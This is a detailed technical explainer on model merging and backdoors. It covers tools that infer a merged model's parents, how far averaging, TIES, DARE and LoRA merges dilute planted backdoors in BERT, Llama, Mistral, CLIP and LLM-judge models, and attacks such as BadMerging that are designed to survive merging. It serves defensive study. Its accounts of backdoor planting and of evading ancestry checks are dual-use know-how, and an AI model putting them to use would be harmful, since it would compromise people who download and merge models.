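Least squares on task vectors requires the right base model, which may be unknown if the merge is undocumented. The tree-building method of Horwitz and colleagues infers which model came first partly from the number of unusually large weights. It worked well on the image models they had trained, but when Li and colleagues tried it on their 16 language model families, it found the base in only three.

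Li and colleagues instead use a third model from the same family. Measured from the base, two fine-tuned models lie in nearly unrelated directions, with an average similarity of 0.023. Measured from one of the fine-tuned models, the base and the other fine-tuned model lie in partly the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.553, because reaching either one means undoing the first model's fine-tuning. The better of their two versions of this test found all 16 bases. With a single third model for comparison, it also identified TIES and SLERP merges as descendants of their base about 96% of the time, but it doesn't identify a merge's parents.

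Judging ancestry by distance from the base model alone can be misleading. In Stemma, a research prototype from August 2026, a merge of two models ended up closer to the base than either parent because the parents' changes partly cancelled out. Someone who assumed that models drift steadily away from their base would have mistaken the merged model for the oldest of the three.

### How modelDNA works

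Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent developers, released modelDNA in July 2026. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. This takes about two minutes and needs no graphics processor.

The program samples 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights from each large matrix. A fixed rule chooses the positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so the program samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. Sampled task vectors therefore add up in the same way as full ones. The program also records summary statistics of each layer. Bin Adil and Aamir call the whole record a fingerprint. It requires no change to the model, unlike the secret prompts and responses that owners plant to prove ownership.

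The first step is a scan that compares the model with a reference database of 37 base models, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The scan combines four kinds of similarity into a probability and returns one of eight verdicts, such as "fine-tune", "likely merge" or "no match". It names an ancestor only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and reports the family as unresolved between 0.50 and 0.90. Bin Adil and Aamir accepted missing some relationships because they considered a false accusation worse.

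They tested the scan on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parentage, with eight possible ancestors for each. The scan ranked the right one first every time, and none of 107 wrong pairings reached 0.90. The lowest correct score was 0.94 and the highest wrong one 0.66. (The paper describes the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty, but its own highest wrong score falls inside it.)

The scan is less useful for merges. It reports a likely merge only if the model matches bases from two different families, but most working merges have parents from a single family. It labeled AlphaMonarch-7B, which has several merges in its ancestry, "same family, unresolved".

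A second step, the decomposition, does the least-squares fit. The user has to name the candidate parents, since the database consists of base models and most parents are fine-tuned ones. The program then finds shares that add up to 1, with the base model taking whatever the others leave:

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0),$$

where $y$ is the sample from the merged model, $x_0$ the sample from the base, $x_i$ the sample from candidate $i$ and $\beta_i$ its share. Because the shares must add up to 1, the program can work with differences from the base. Fitting the raw weights would fail, because the candidates are nearly identical there and small errors would swing the answer wildly.

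Any extra candidate, even an irrelevant one, improves the fit a little. The program therefore measures the fraction of the best single candidate's error that disappears when it allows a mixture. This fraction is close to 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge fine-tuned afterwards, and about 0.25 for a fine-tuned model that isn't a merge. The program declares a merge at 0.30 or above, which leaves a narrow margin for telling the last two cases apart.

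### Accuracy on published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the decomposition on three models with known origins. Only the first two are merges of the candidates they supplied:

| Model | Known origin | Shares found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | SLERP of two parents, with shares that vary by layer | 0.644, 0.356 | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | DARE and TIES with three parents: 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347, 0.291 | Ambiguous |
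| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descends from Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys | Single parent |

NeuralPipe's recipe changes each parent's share gradually from layer to layer, following one curve for the attention weights and the opposite curve for the other large matrices. The shares fitted for each layer had a correlation of 0.999 with the published attention curve, and none was off by more than 0.048. For the other matrices, the correlation was 0.970, and the only visible error was in the first layer, where the parents were so similar that the split made almost no difference.

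The overall figures of 0.644 and 0.356 differ from the averages of the published curves, which are both about 0.5, because least squares gives more influence to layers in which the parents differ most. When the parents' shares vary by layer, the figures for each layer are a better guide to the recipe.

For Monarch-7B, the fit came within 0.011 of every published share but removed only 21.9% of the error left by the best single candidate. By that second measure, Monarch-7B looked less like a merge than a typical fine-tuned model does, probably because DARE adds noise. Someone who read only the verdict would not have known that the fit recovered the shares almost exactly.

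No outside group appears to have evaluated modelDNA yet. Bin Adil and Aamir have published their code and stored samples, so others can repeat the calculations. The two merges' creators had published the recipes. But two merges are a very small sample, and both have parents derived from Mistral 7B.

Stemma is a separate program that uses the same idea. Its results suggest where the approach is weaker, though they don't test modelDNA itself. On four test merges, it reported no false parents and found 79% of the true ones. The average error in the estimated shares was 0.0004 for the DARE merge and 0.027 for the SLERP merge. For the two TIES merges, the average error was 0.126, and Stemma found only 58% of the parents. So if a merge may have used TIES, a model that is assigned no share may still be a parent.

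### When the answer misleads

A missing parent can inflate the shares of the others. If B is absent from the list in the first example, the best fit gives A a share of 0.82 instead of 0.7, and the remaining error is about a third as long as the merged task vector. A large remaining error suggests that something is missing but doesn't identify it. Nobody can add a deleted model to the list unless someone kept a copy, which rules out many of the leaderboard's ancestors.

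Merges of merges have more than one correct description. Suppose someone averages A and B to make C, then averages C with D. The result is a quarter A, a quarter B and half D, the same as merging all three at once in those proportions. If the list of candidate parents contains A, B, C and D, many combinations fit equally well, because C can replace equal parts of A and B. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the program AlphaMonarch's more distant ancestors but not Monarch-7B, it assigned 0.44 to one of them. That number reflects shared ancestry, but a reader could easily mistake it for a proportion used in the merge.

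Fine-tuning after the merge adds a change that came from none of the parents. If that change is small and points in a new direction, the estimated share of each parent stays roughly right, but the evidence for a merge weakens. A backdoor planted during this later training would be in the part of the weights that the fit leaves unexplained.

Near-identical parents are hard to tell apart because shifting some of one's share to the other barely changes the merged model. The program warns the user when two task vectors have a correlation above 0.95. Two of Monarch's parents had a correlation of 0.987, and the fit still estimated each parent's share correctly. For parents this similar, though, the estimate of their combined share is more reliable than the estimates of their individual shares.

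The decomposition rejects merges that stack layers from different models. It also can't detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another's outputs, because the two models needn't share any weights. Someone can hide a model's origin by reordering its units, which defeats a comparison by position. According to the model card for Stemma, someone who knows its sampling scheme can evade that program too.

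### What the parents' names leave open

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show whether any parent was compromised, because the fit assigns one share to each parent's whole task vector, including any backdoor. An attacker could also plant a backdoor in a popular model with a little extra training and publish it under another name. The clean model and the altered copy would have almost the same task vector, so the fit might select the clean model even if the merge used the copy.

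A tester who knows the names of a merged model's parents knows which models to examine. If one parent later turns out to have a backdoor, its name also helps the tester find other merges that include that parent. The recovered share is an estimate of the merge coefficient, which affects how much of the backdoor remains.

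## Choosing merge weights and methods: how much of an ordinary backdoor remains

Whoever merges the models chooses how much of each component's task vector enters the merged model by setting the merge coefficients, but these don't determine how much of a backdoor survives. The tests in this section concern ordinary backdoors, which an attacker planted without regard to later merging. In these tests, a coefficient of one half left anything from almost none of the backdoor to nearly all of it. Smaller coefficients usually, but not always, brought the attack success rate close to that of a clean model.

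### The arithmetic of dilution

Dilution is the weakening of a component model's behavior when a merge scales down its task vector and mixes it with others. Averaging $N$ models gives each a coefficient of $1/N$, whereas task arithmetic often uses 0.3 regardless of the number of models. Averaging therefore retains more of each task vector than task arithmetic does when merging two or three models, but less when merging four or more. With six models, for example, the coefficient is 0.17 for averaging and 0.3 for task arithmetic.

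For merges of merges there is a simple rule. Let $s_i$ be the share of some ancestor's task vector that parent $i$ contains. The merged model's share is then

$$s_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i \lambda_i s_i .$$

Suppose that A carries a backdoor, that B, C and D are clean and unrelated to it, and that every merge is a 50/50 average:

| Merge | Share of A's task vector in the result |
|---|---|
| A with B | 1/2 |
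| The result with C | 1/4 |
| That result with D | 1/8 |
| A merge of A and B with a merge of A and C | 1/2 |
| Two models that other people fine-tuned from A | 1 |

Three successive merges with unrelated clean models leave one eighth of A's task vector. The fourth row shows a merge of two children that each carry half of A. The result still carries half, and so does any further average of models from a pool in which every member carries half. The related models on the leaderboard may have been close to this situation. In the last row, both parents contain all of A's task vector plus some changes of their own, so averaging them doesn't dilute A.

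Task arithmetic can even amplify an ancestor's contribution. Merging four models fine-tuned from A, each with a coefficient of 0.3, adds 1.2 times A's task vector. A published recipe lists only the direct parents' coefficients, so working out an earlier ancestor's share also requires knowing the ancestry.

This arithmetic describes weights and doesn't predict behavior. A classifier picks the answer with the highest score, so a backdoor works whenever it raises the attacker's answer above the others. In a hypothetical review classifier, "positive" leads "negative" by 4 points on a typical positive review, and the trigger adds 10 points to "negative". If merging doesn't change that lead and shrinks the trigger's effect in proportion to the coefficient (real networks are less orderly), the trigger adds 5 points at a coefficient of one half. That is still enough to change the answer on a typical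 review, and the attack success rate stays near 100%. At one third, the trigger adds 3.3 points, and the attack works only on reviews where the lead was less than that. A backdoor may therefore seem unaffected by one merge but fail on most inputs after a merge with a somewhat lower coefficient.

### Averaging text classifiers

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed averaging as a defense. Someone who distrusts a model averages it with other models for the same task, hoping to weaken the backdoor. The other models can have backdoors too, as long as they are different ones.

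Most of the tests used BERT, an early language model that people fine-tune for classification, on four tasks:

- SST-2: deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
- OLID: recognizing offensive tweets
- AG News: sorting news stories into four topics
- QNLI: deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question

The researchers planted one of five known kinds of backdoor in each model. The triggers were rare words (BadNet), an inserted sentence (InsertSent), an unusual sentence structure (Syntactic), swapped synonyms (LWS), and scattered words associated with the attacker's label (BITE). On SST-2, all five made the model classify reviews with the trigger as negative.

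| Attack success rate on SST-2 | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models and a clean one | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Averaging with one clean model gave every backdoor a coefficient of 50%. If we subtract the clean model's rate throughout, between 28% (Syntactic) and 58% (LWS) of the backdoor's effect remained. In the merge of six, the coefficient was about 17%, and the remaining effect ranged from almost nothing for InsertSent to 15% for BITE. The remaining effect isn't proportional to the coefficient.

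The defense did not reduce accuracy here. The merge of six models classified 93.0% of ordinary reviews correctly, slightly more than any of the backdoored models did alone.

The clean model contributed surprisingly little. When Arora and colleagues averaged only the five backdoored models, BadNet still fell to 17.3%. The other four models had learned the same task from data without BadNet's trigger, so they were effectively clean for that trigger. This weakening depends on the backdoors being different. If several honest developers fine-tuned on the same public dataset, and an attacker had planted tampered examples in it, their models could all have the same backdoor, and averaging them might not weaken it.

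### Why a clean model's rate matters

The last column of the table is a floor, the score a merge would still get if it removed the backdoor completely. Even a clean model calls some triggered positive reviews negative, partly because adding the trigger alters the text. The floor is highest for BITE, at about 41%, probably because BITE rewrites a sentence so heavily that the result may really be more negative.

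The difference is largest on OLID, where the attacker wants offensive tweets to pass as inoffensive. Averaged over the five backdoors, the merge of six had an attack success rate of 50.5%, against 96.8% for the backdoored models. A clean classifier also mislabeled 42.4% of the same tweets as inoffensive, so only about 8 points of the merge's 50.5% are due to the backdoors.

Those 8 points are an average. For InsertSent on OLID, the rate was 55.3% after merging and 39.3% for the clean model, a gap of 16 points. On QNLI, the average rate was 26.5% after merging and 15.4% for a clean model. The merged rate is lower than on OLID, but more of it, 11.1 points, comes from the backdoors. On AG News, the clean model's rate was only 2.1%, and the merged model came within a point of it.

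The same correction applies to the paper's headline claim that merging reduces the attack success rate by about 75%. The rate could not have fallen to zero on these tests, because even clean models averaged 20% over the four datasets. Merging brought the average to about 26%.

### The choice of partner

In the SST-2 table, the other models had trained on SST-2 too. People who merge downloaded models seldom have such close matches, so Arora and colleagues also averaged the backdoored SST-2 models with clean sentiment models trained on other reviews:

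| Clean partner, each with a coefficient of one half | BadNet | InsertSent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SST-2 | 59.3% | 34.7% |
| Trained on Amazon reviews | 78.0% | 23.9% |
| Trained on Yelp reviews | 84.8% | 72.9% |
| Trained on IMDB film reviews | 99.5% | 99.4% |

Merging with the IMDB model left both backdoors working almost perfectly, although IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews and the coefficient was the same in all four rows. Evidently, a partner trained on a similar subject does not always weaken a backdoor. Adding more partners weakened the backdoors in every case. When the merge included the Amazon, Yelp and IMDB models, each weighted at a quarter, the attack success rate fell to 13.1% for BadNet and 5.1% for InsertSent. Accuracy was about 91%, one or two points below that of the backdoored models alone.

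The IMDB result may have occurred because fine-tuning moved that partner's weights less. IMDB is a much smaller dataset than the other two, and a model trained on fewer examples usually stays closer to its base. A model with a small task vector contributes little to a merge, even with a merge weight of one half.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they varied how long they trained each model before averaging one backdoored model with one clean one. When the backdoored model had trained three times as long as the clean one, the attack success rate was 67.3%, far higher than for the other combinations. Unequal training mattered much less in merges of six models. Across 200 random combinations of models with different training lengths, the attack success rate varied but stayed well below the rates of the backdoored models alone.

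Anyone who has the base model can measure the length of each task vector before merging. If one is unusually long, equal coefficients won't give the models equal influence. The extra length doesn't indicate a backdoor, since the author may just have trained on more data.

Cutting the share of poisoned training examples from 20%, the level used in most tests, to 1% had surprisingly little effect. It lowered the LWS backdoor's success rate on triggered reviews from 97.9% to 81.2% before merging, and from 32.0% to 26.8% after the six-model merge.

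To imitate ordinary practice, Arora and colleagues also took eight sentiment models from Hugging Face, knowing little about how they had been trained, and averaged the backdoored model with every pair of them. All 28 merges used BERT models and gave each of the three models equal weight. Attack success rates dropped markedly, and for BITE they came close to a clean model's.

### Larger language models

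BERT is tiny by current standards, but the same study also tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. On SST-2, merging reduced BadNet to 7.0% in Llama and 5.0% in Mistral. The other backdoors were also lower than in BERT, except for InsertSent in Mistral, which was slightly higher at 4.7%. On QNLI, the BadNet rates were 9.0% in Llama and 8.0% in Mistral.

These are still classification results. Arora and colleagues also tried three backdoors in models that had learned to follow instructions, merging with a clean model each time:

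| What the backdoor does | Backdoored model | Merged model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases judgments toward "positive" | 92% | 18% | 15% |
| Makes the model produce a fixed malicious text | 98.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Makes answers mention a brand | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The third backdoor barely worked even before the merge, so it is a poor test, and the other two are more informative. In the first, merging the backdoored model with a clean one almost eliminated the backdoor's effect, whereas the same procedure left BadNet at 59.3% in BERT. A bigger model doesn't explain all of that difference, because the backdoor, the training and the clean model also differed.

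In the second case, the merged model scored between the clean and backdoored models it was made from on four common benchmarks of general ability. On one of them, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the clean model scored 61.8, the backdoored model 50.0 and the merged model 55.5. Someone who already had the clean model would have been better off using it alone.

### Six image models with different tasks

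People also merge models to combine different skills, in which case the other models haven't learned the attacker's task. Zhang and colleagues tested this case with CLIP, a pre-trained model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names and picking the closest match. They fine-tuned only the part that processes pictures, so all the models being merged represented the class names identically.

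One component recognized everyday objects from the CIFAR100 dataset and carried the backdoor, which made it assign any picture with a small patch to a class the attacker chose. The five clean components recognized car models, scenes, satellite photographs, road signs and pet breeds. The researchers tried several published backdoors under five merging methods. The fifth, Surgery, adds to AdaMerging a small module that corrects the merged model's internal features.

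| Merging method | BadNets | TrojanNN | Dynamic Backdoor | Accuracy over the six tasks, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Task arithmetic | 5.0% | 8.4% | 20.9% | 76.5% |
| TIES | 2.0% | 2.4% | 12.9% | 75.0% |
| RegMean | 1.2% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 77.5% |
| AdaMerging | 3.8% | 5.5% | 28.3% | 82.7% |
| Surgery | 1.3% | 2.4% | 16.0% | 84.5% |

A merged model without a backdoor assigned at most 0.3% of the patched pictures to the attacker's class. BadNets, the image counterpart of Arora's BadNet, therefore still had a measurable effect after merging, but it no longer worked reliably under any merging method.

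Dynamic Backdoor survived far better, with success rates from 5.4% to 28.3%. Zhang and colleagues still count it among the attacks that fail. They say in their introduction that all existing attacks stay below 20%, although their own results for this one go higher. A 28% success rate is low for an attacker who has one chance, but someone who can submit ten pictures to a system will probably succeed with at least one.

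To see why most of these backdoors weaken, the researchers examined the merged model's internal features for patched pictures. At a coefficient of 1, the features form a tight cluster regardless of what the pictures show, and the model assigns the whole cluster to the attacker's class. As the coefficient decreases, each picture's features move away from the cluster, and at zero they are scattered according to what the pictures show. The base model could already recognize many of these objects, so without the attacker's influence the merged model tends to classify them correctly.

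In Dynamic Backdoor, the attacker also adjusts the patch during training. The adjusted patch may make even a clean model more likely to assign pictures to the attacker's class, and a smaller coefficient can't remove that part of the effect.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different dataset, ImageNet100, for the attacker's component. BadNets stayed below 1.1% under every method. Dynamic Backdoor ranged from 3.2% to 25.1%, but the order of the methods changed. AdaMerging, which had left the most of it in the first series, now left 6.8%, and task arithmetic left the most. Two datasets are too few to rank the methods reliably.

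The researchers also averaged components with the same task. As they included more, the success rates of the ordinary backdoors quickly fell to zero.

### One weight under different methods

Merging methods treat an individual weight very differently, so the choice of method might be expected to matter a great deal. Suppose a backdoored component changed some weight by 0.9 and the two other components left it unchanged.

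| Method | Change to the weight in the merged model |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.3 |
| Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3 | 0.27 |
| TIES before scaling | 0.9 |
| TIES with a coefficient of 0.3 | 0.27 |
| DARE dropping 90% of changes, then averaging | 3.0 with a probability of one in ten, otherwise 0 |

TIES has only one non-zero value to average here, so the change stays at 0.9 before scaling. DARE sets the 0.9 to zero nine times out of ten and otherwise raises it to 9, so its expected value remains 0.9. Averaging then reduces the expected value to 0.3. The result for a single weight is very noisy, but a layer adds up the effects of thousands of weights, so much of the noise should cancel out.

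With ten components instead of three, averaging would reduce the change to 0.09, while TIES would still leave it at 0.9. Judging by this weight alone, TIES is a bad choice for anyone worried about backdoors, and it should get worse as more components are merged.

The measurements don't support this. In the six-model merges of Arora and colleagues, TIES left BadNet at 12.5% on SST-2 and averaging left it at 12.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Across all five backdoors, TIES was slightly better than averaging on three of the datasets and slightly worse on the fourth. Zhang and colleagues found less of BadNets and Dynamic Backdoor after TIES than after task arithmetic in both series.

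Scaling is part of the explanation. With Zhang and colleagues' coefficient of 0.3, TIES and task arithmetic both pass 0.27 in the example. The example also assumes a large change that nothing opposes. TIES deletes any part of a backdoor that consists of small changes or of changes that conflict with those of other components, whereas task arithmetic still adds 30% of it. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues observed that TIES and RegMean produce merged models closer to the base than the other methods do.

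In one test, TIES was a worse defense than averaging, as the example suggests. Arora and colleagues merged backdoored SST-2 models with the clean IMDB, Yelp and Amazon models. Training on different data may change different weights, which would leave more of the backdoor's changes unopposed. This is a guess, since the researchers didn't examine the weights.

The two studies may be compatible. In a large merge, averaging shrinks an unopposed change the most, while task arithmetic at 0.3 also keeps the small and opposed changes that TIES removes. TIES could well fall between the two in how much of a backdoor remains. This order is only a plausible reading, because neither study ran all three methods on the same set of components with different tasks.

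Arora and colleagues also tested Fisher merging, which gives more influence over each weight to the model estimated to depend on it more. It did about as well as averaging on SST-2. On QNLI, it left BadNet's attack success rate at 31.5%, compared with 21.3% after averaging, and the merged model's accuracy was about a point lower.

Neither study included DARE. DARE drops weight changes at random, so there is no obvious reason why it would remove a backdoor and spare a skill. Until a test shows otherwise, it is reasonable to expect that using DARE before averaging would dilute a backdoor about as much as averaging alone.

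### Judges that were both backdoored

Some language models grade other models' answers, and a backdoor in such a judge lets an attacker get a good grade by putting a trigger in the answer. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, trained judges based on Mistral 7B to score answers from 1 to 5. The backdoor made a judge give a 5 to answers containing the trigger. The attack success rate was the share of triggered answers that received a 5.

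The researchers then averaged the weights of two judges, one that assigned scores and one that chose the better of two answers. Developers already merge such pairs to get a judge that can do both. In this case both judges had backdoors, and each had a coefficient of one half. They tested three attacks, which differed in how much of the training data the attacker could control:

| Attacker's control of the training data | Attack success rate before and after merging | Clean accuracy before and after merging |
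|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 93.8% → 0% | 45.0% → 53.8% |
| Intermediate | 25.0% → 0% | 46.2% → 42.5% |
| Weakest | 1.25% → 1.25% | 55.0% → 35.0% |

Against the strongest attack, merging two backdoored judges worked better than anything in the BERT experiments did at the same coefficient. The average score for triggered answers fell from 4.9 to 1.62, close to the 1.51 that an untampered judge gave, and the merged model had no working backdoor. The two backdoors may not have reinforced each other, because one judge had learned to express its bias as a number and the other as a choice between two answers.

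The test used only 80 answers. Zero successes out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 4%.

Clean accuracy here means how often the judge gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. Merging raised it in the first case but lowered it in the other two, by 20 points in the last. The backdoor in that last case hardly worked before the merge, so merging lowered accuracy without improving safety. Tong and colleagues emphasize the first case, but someone who merges as a precaution doesn't know which of the three applies.

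### Merged adapters

Many authors publish an adapter instead of a complete model. The most common type, LoRA, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each affected layer. The product $AB$ is that layer's task vector. An adapter for Llama 2 7B is about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that shared adapters are a more promising route for an attacker because a language model from an unknown publisher rarely becomes popular.

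An earlier version of that work contains a test of merging. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, combined a math adapter and a code adapter for Llama 2 7B, one of them backdoored. They added the matrices instead of averaging them:

$$(A_1+A_2)(B_1+B_2) = A_1B_1 + A_2B_2 + A_1B_2 + A_2B_1 .$$

If the first adapter has the backdoor, its whole task vector, $A_1B_1$, appears in the sum with a coefficient of 1. Adding adapters this way doesn't dilute either of them, but it introduces the last two terms, which neither adapter has on its own and which may interfere with both.

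(Averaging has a catch of its own. Someone who halves the sums of $A$ and $B$ separately multiplies every term by a quarter, so a "50/50" merge of this kind retains a quarter of each task vector. Averaging the finished products retains half.)

One of the backdoors made answers to questions about a certain company mention a different company. Clean adapters never did this.

| Backdoored adapter | Used alone | Added to the clean adapter | Used with Llama 2 Chat |
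|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 92.5% | 80% | 60% |
| Code | 85% | 55% | 15% |

(The paper's running text gives 90% for the merged adapters, but that number comes from a different experiment. The results listed for this merge are 80% and 55%.)

A second backdoor made the model write negatively about a politician. A language model rated how positive the answers were, from 0 to 100. The answers scored about 32 with the backdoored math adapter alone, 45 after the merge, and 78 when both merged adapters were clean. Merging raised the backdoored code adapter's score from about 30 to 60. By this measure, too, merging weakened the math adapter's backdoor less than the code adapter's.

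For the last column of the table, Liu and colleagues applied each adapter to the chat version of Llama 2 instead of the base model it was trained on. The chat version is itself a fine-tuned model, so this amounts to task arithmetic with both coefficients at 1. The backdoor in the code adapter fell from 85% to 15% even though the adapter's task vector was not scaled down. Other components of a merge can evidently disrupt a backdoor, but the math adapter's backdoor stayed mostly intact.

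Adding the adapters together preserved their skills. On a math benchmark, the base model answered 27.7% of the questions correctly, the model with two clean adapters answered 31.4%, and the model with the backdoored math adapter in the pair answered about 31%. A user who merged these adapters would have been satisfied with the result, even though the content backdoor would have worked on at least half of the relevant questions.

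### What changing the recipe can gain

When all the components do the same task, adding more of them is a precaution that reduces accuracy little or not at all. On SST-2, the six-model average brought most of the backdoors close to the floor without reducing accuracy, and using models trained on other reviews lowered accuracy by only a point or two. Suitable models are hard to find because they need the same base and task as the suspect component but independent ancestry. A related model may carry the same backdoor, and then the shares add up again.

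Combining different skills involves a trade-off, because a smaller coefficient weakens a component's skill along with its backdoor. For this reason, plain averaging doesn't perform well enough when the tasks differ, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their six-task experiments. A more elaborate method can preserve more of the skill and less of the backdoor. RegMean left less of every backdoor in the table than task arithmetic did, and its accuracy was one point higher. AdaMerging was about six points more accurate than task arithmetic, but in one of the two series it retained more of Dynamic Backdoor. These results cover one family of image models, so they are a reason to try RegMean but don't establish that it is safer for a language model.

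Coefficients that vary by layer might separate a skill from a backdoor if the two occupy different parts of the model. Liu and colleagues found such a case when they deleted the part of the backdoored math adapter that acts on the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. The share of answers that mentioned the wrong company fell from 92.5% to 35%, and the score on the math benchmark didn't fall. But they knew the trigger and could measure the effect of each deletion on the backdoor. Someone without the trigger can only measure the effect on the skill. Another attacker's backdoor may also be in different layers.

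For the same reason, tuning a coefficient is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor. At a coefficient of 0.5, measured attack success rates ranged from 0% to 99.5%, and clean accuracy did not indicate how high the rate would be. Users can lower the coefficient of the component they trust least, but they lose some of the skill they chose it for. If they can do without that skill, setting the coefficient to zero removes the component's entire contribution, provided no other model in the merge descends from it.

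The results also apply only to attackers who didn't plan for a merge. Zhang and colleagues designed a backdoor to withstand small coefficients, and in the same six-task merges it worked on more than 96% of patched pictures under all five methods.

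## Backdoors designed to survive merging

An ordinary backdoor weakens in a merge because the attacker trained it to work at full strength, and the merge reduces it to a third or a tenth of that. An attacker who expects this can choose a trigger that already misleads the base model, so that the attack depends less on the planted change, or can plant a larger change than necessary, so that enough of it remains after scaling. BadMerging, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, uses the first method. LoBAM uses both, and Merge Hijacking, an attack on language models, relies mainly on the second.

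### Controlling both ends of the path

Suppose the clean components of a merge stay fixed while the compromised component's coefficient rises from 0 to 1. The merged model's features for a triggered image (the numbers it uses to represent the image) then move along a path. Only the base model and the clean components determine where the path starts, but the compromised component mostly determines where it ends, because the clean components never learned anything about the trigger.

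An ordinary backdoor controls the model's answer only when the merging coefficient is 1. The person merging chooses a smaller coefficient, often 0.3 or less, at which the real content of the image still determines the answer.

BadMerging also controls the start. Image classifiers have weaknesses that nobody planted, and someone with a model's weights can compute a small patch that makes the model classify almost any picture as, say, an aquarium fish. The attacker doesn't have the clean components but has the base model, since every contributor starts from it. A patch fitted to the base model usually keeps working after someone adds the clean components, because task vectors for different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions (their average cosine similarity was 0.042). The attacker then trains the compromised component to give the same wrong answer to the same patch.

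Some invented numbers show why this makes the coefficient almost irrelevant. The table lists how far the attacker's class leads the best other class on a triggered image, assuming that the lead changes in a straight line:

| Coefficient | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | −6 | −4.8 | −2.4 | 0 | 6 |
| Backdoor that controls both ends | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

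The ordinary backdoor works only above 0.5. The other one works everywhere, and lowering the coefficient can't stop it.

In practice, some images were assigned to the attacker's class at both ends of the range of merging coefficients but not in between. BadMerging therefore also trains the component on mixtures of the features from the two ends, which imitate intermediate coefficients. The failures probably occur because the features follow a curved path as the coefficient changes. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute them to the irregular shape of the region that belongs to the attacker's class. But a CLIP model scores each class by an inner product, which makes that region convex, so a straight path between two points in it would stay inside. Training on the mixtures would also help if the path is curved, because it increases the attacker's class's lead over the other classes between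 the two ends.

### Neither half is enough

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack in the six-task merges where ordinary backdoors had mostly failed, and also tested each half of it separately. In the table, "patch alone" means a patch fitted to the base model, with no backdoor in the component. "Training alone" means a component trained with BadMerging's method, but with a patch that doesn't mislead the base model.

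| Merging method | Patch alone | Training alone | Full BadMerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 18.2% | 21.8% | 98.1% |
| TIES | 52.3% | 5.2% | 99.3% |
| RegMean | 42.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| AdaMerging | 23.2% | 7.9% | 99.5% |
| Surgery | 11.5% | 2.4% | 99.2% |

These are attack success rates with CIFAR100 as the attacker's dataset. With ImageNet100, the full attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time under every method, the patch alone 24% to 51% of the time, and the training alone at most 6%.

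The patch alone worked best after TIES and RegMean, which produce merged models closer to the base. With CIFAR100, those methods left less of every ordinary backdoor than task arithmetic did. A method that keeps the merged model close to the base therefore gives some protection against an attacker who didn't plan for a merge, but it helps one who fitted a patch to the base model.

The "patch alone" column is also the fair baseline for this attack, because its patch fools a clean merge 11% to 52% of the time, while an arbitrary patch does so at most 0.3% of the time. The compromised component accounts for the rest of the attack's success rate, 47 to 88 percentage points depending on the method.

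In another test, Zhang and colleagues merged only the five clean components, with none for CIFAR100, and the patch still worked on 96% to 98% of CIFAR100 pictures. Adding a clean CIFAR100 component largely repairs this weakness, because the merged model then recognizes those objects properly, whereas adding the compromised one does not. Someone who discovers such a backdoor would therefore need to replace the compromised component with a clean one for the same task, because removing the component alone would leave the model vulnerable to the patch on that task.

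The attack barely changed ordinary accuracy, which averaged within 0.2 points of a clean merge over the six tasks under all five methods. The backdoor detectors that the researchers tried didn't flag the model.

Adding more tasks to the merge weakened the backdoor only slowly. The attack success rate was 100% with two tasks, 98.1% with six and 92.5% with eight. The coefficient was 0.3 throughout, so dilution can't explain the decline. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to interference from the other components. A pattern too faint to see also worked as the patch, on 94.5% to 98.5% of pictures. One component could hold 15 separate backdoors with an average success rate of 96.5%.

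Keeping the merge recipe secret protects very little against the backdoor. When the attacker knew exactly which clean components would be in the merge, the attack's success rate rose only from 98.1% to 100%.

### Reaching other people's tasks

The attacker can also target a task that another contributor supplied, as in the earlier example of a speed limit sign read as a stop sign. The components share CLIP's text encoder, which represents "stop sign" identically in all of them, so the attacker can train triggered images to match that representation without the road-sign data. This requires the name of the class and a few pictures of it, but not the other classes in the task.

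Zhang and colleagues targeted one class from each of the five clean tasks. For a type of forest, an aircraft cabin and a breed of cat, the attack success rate was at least 97.9% under every merging method. It ranged from 92.9% to 99.1% for the stop sign and from 89.2% to 96.3% for one car model. The traffic sign and car tasks contain many classes with similar names, which are harder to separate. Ordinary backdoors aimed at the same car model never succeeded more than 2.5% of the time.

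The compromised component made a clearer difference here. Without it, the patch aimed at the car model worked on only 49% to 64% of pictures. The attack was also somewhat less effective on a larger CLIP model, with success rates of 79% to 88% for the car model.

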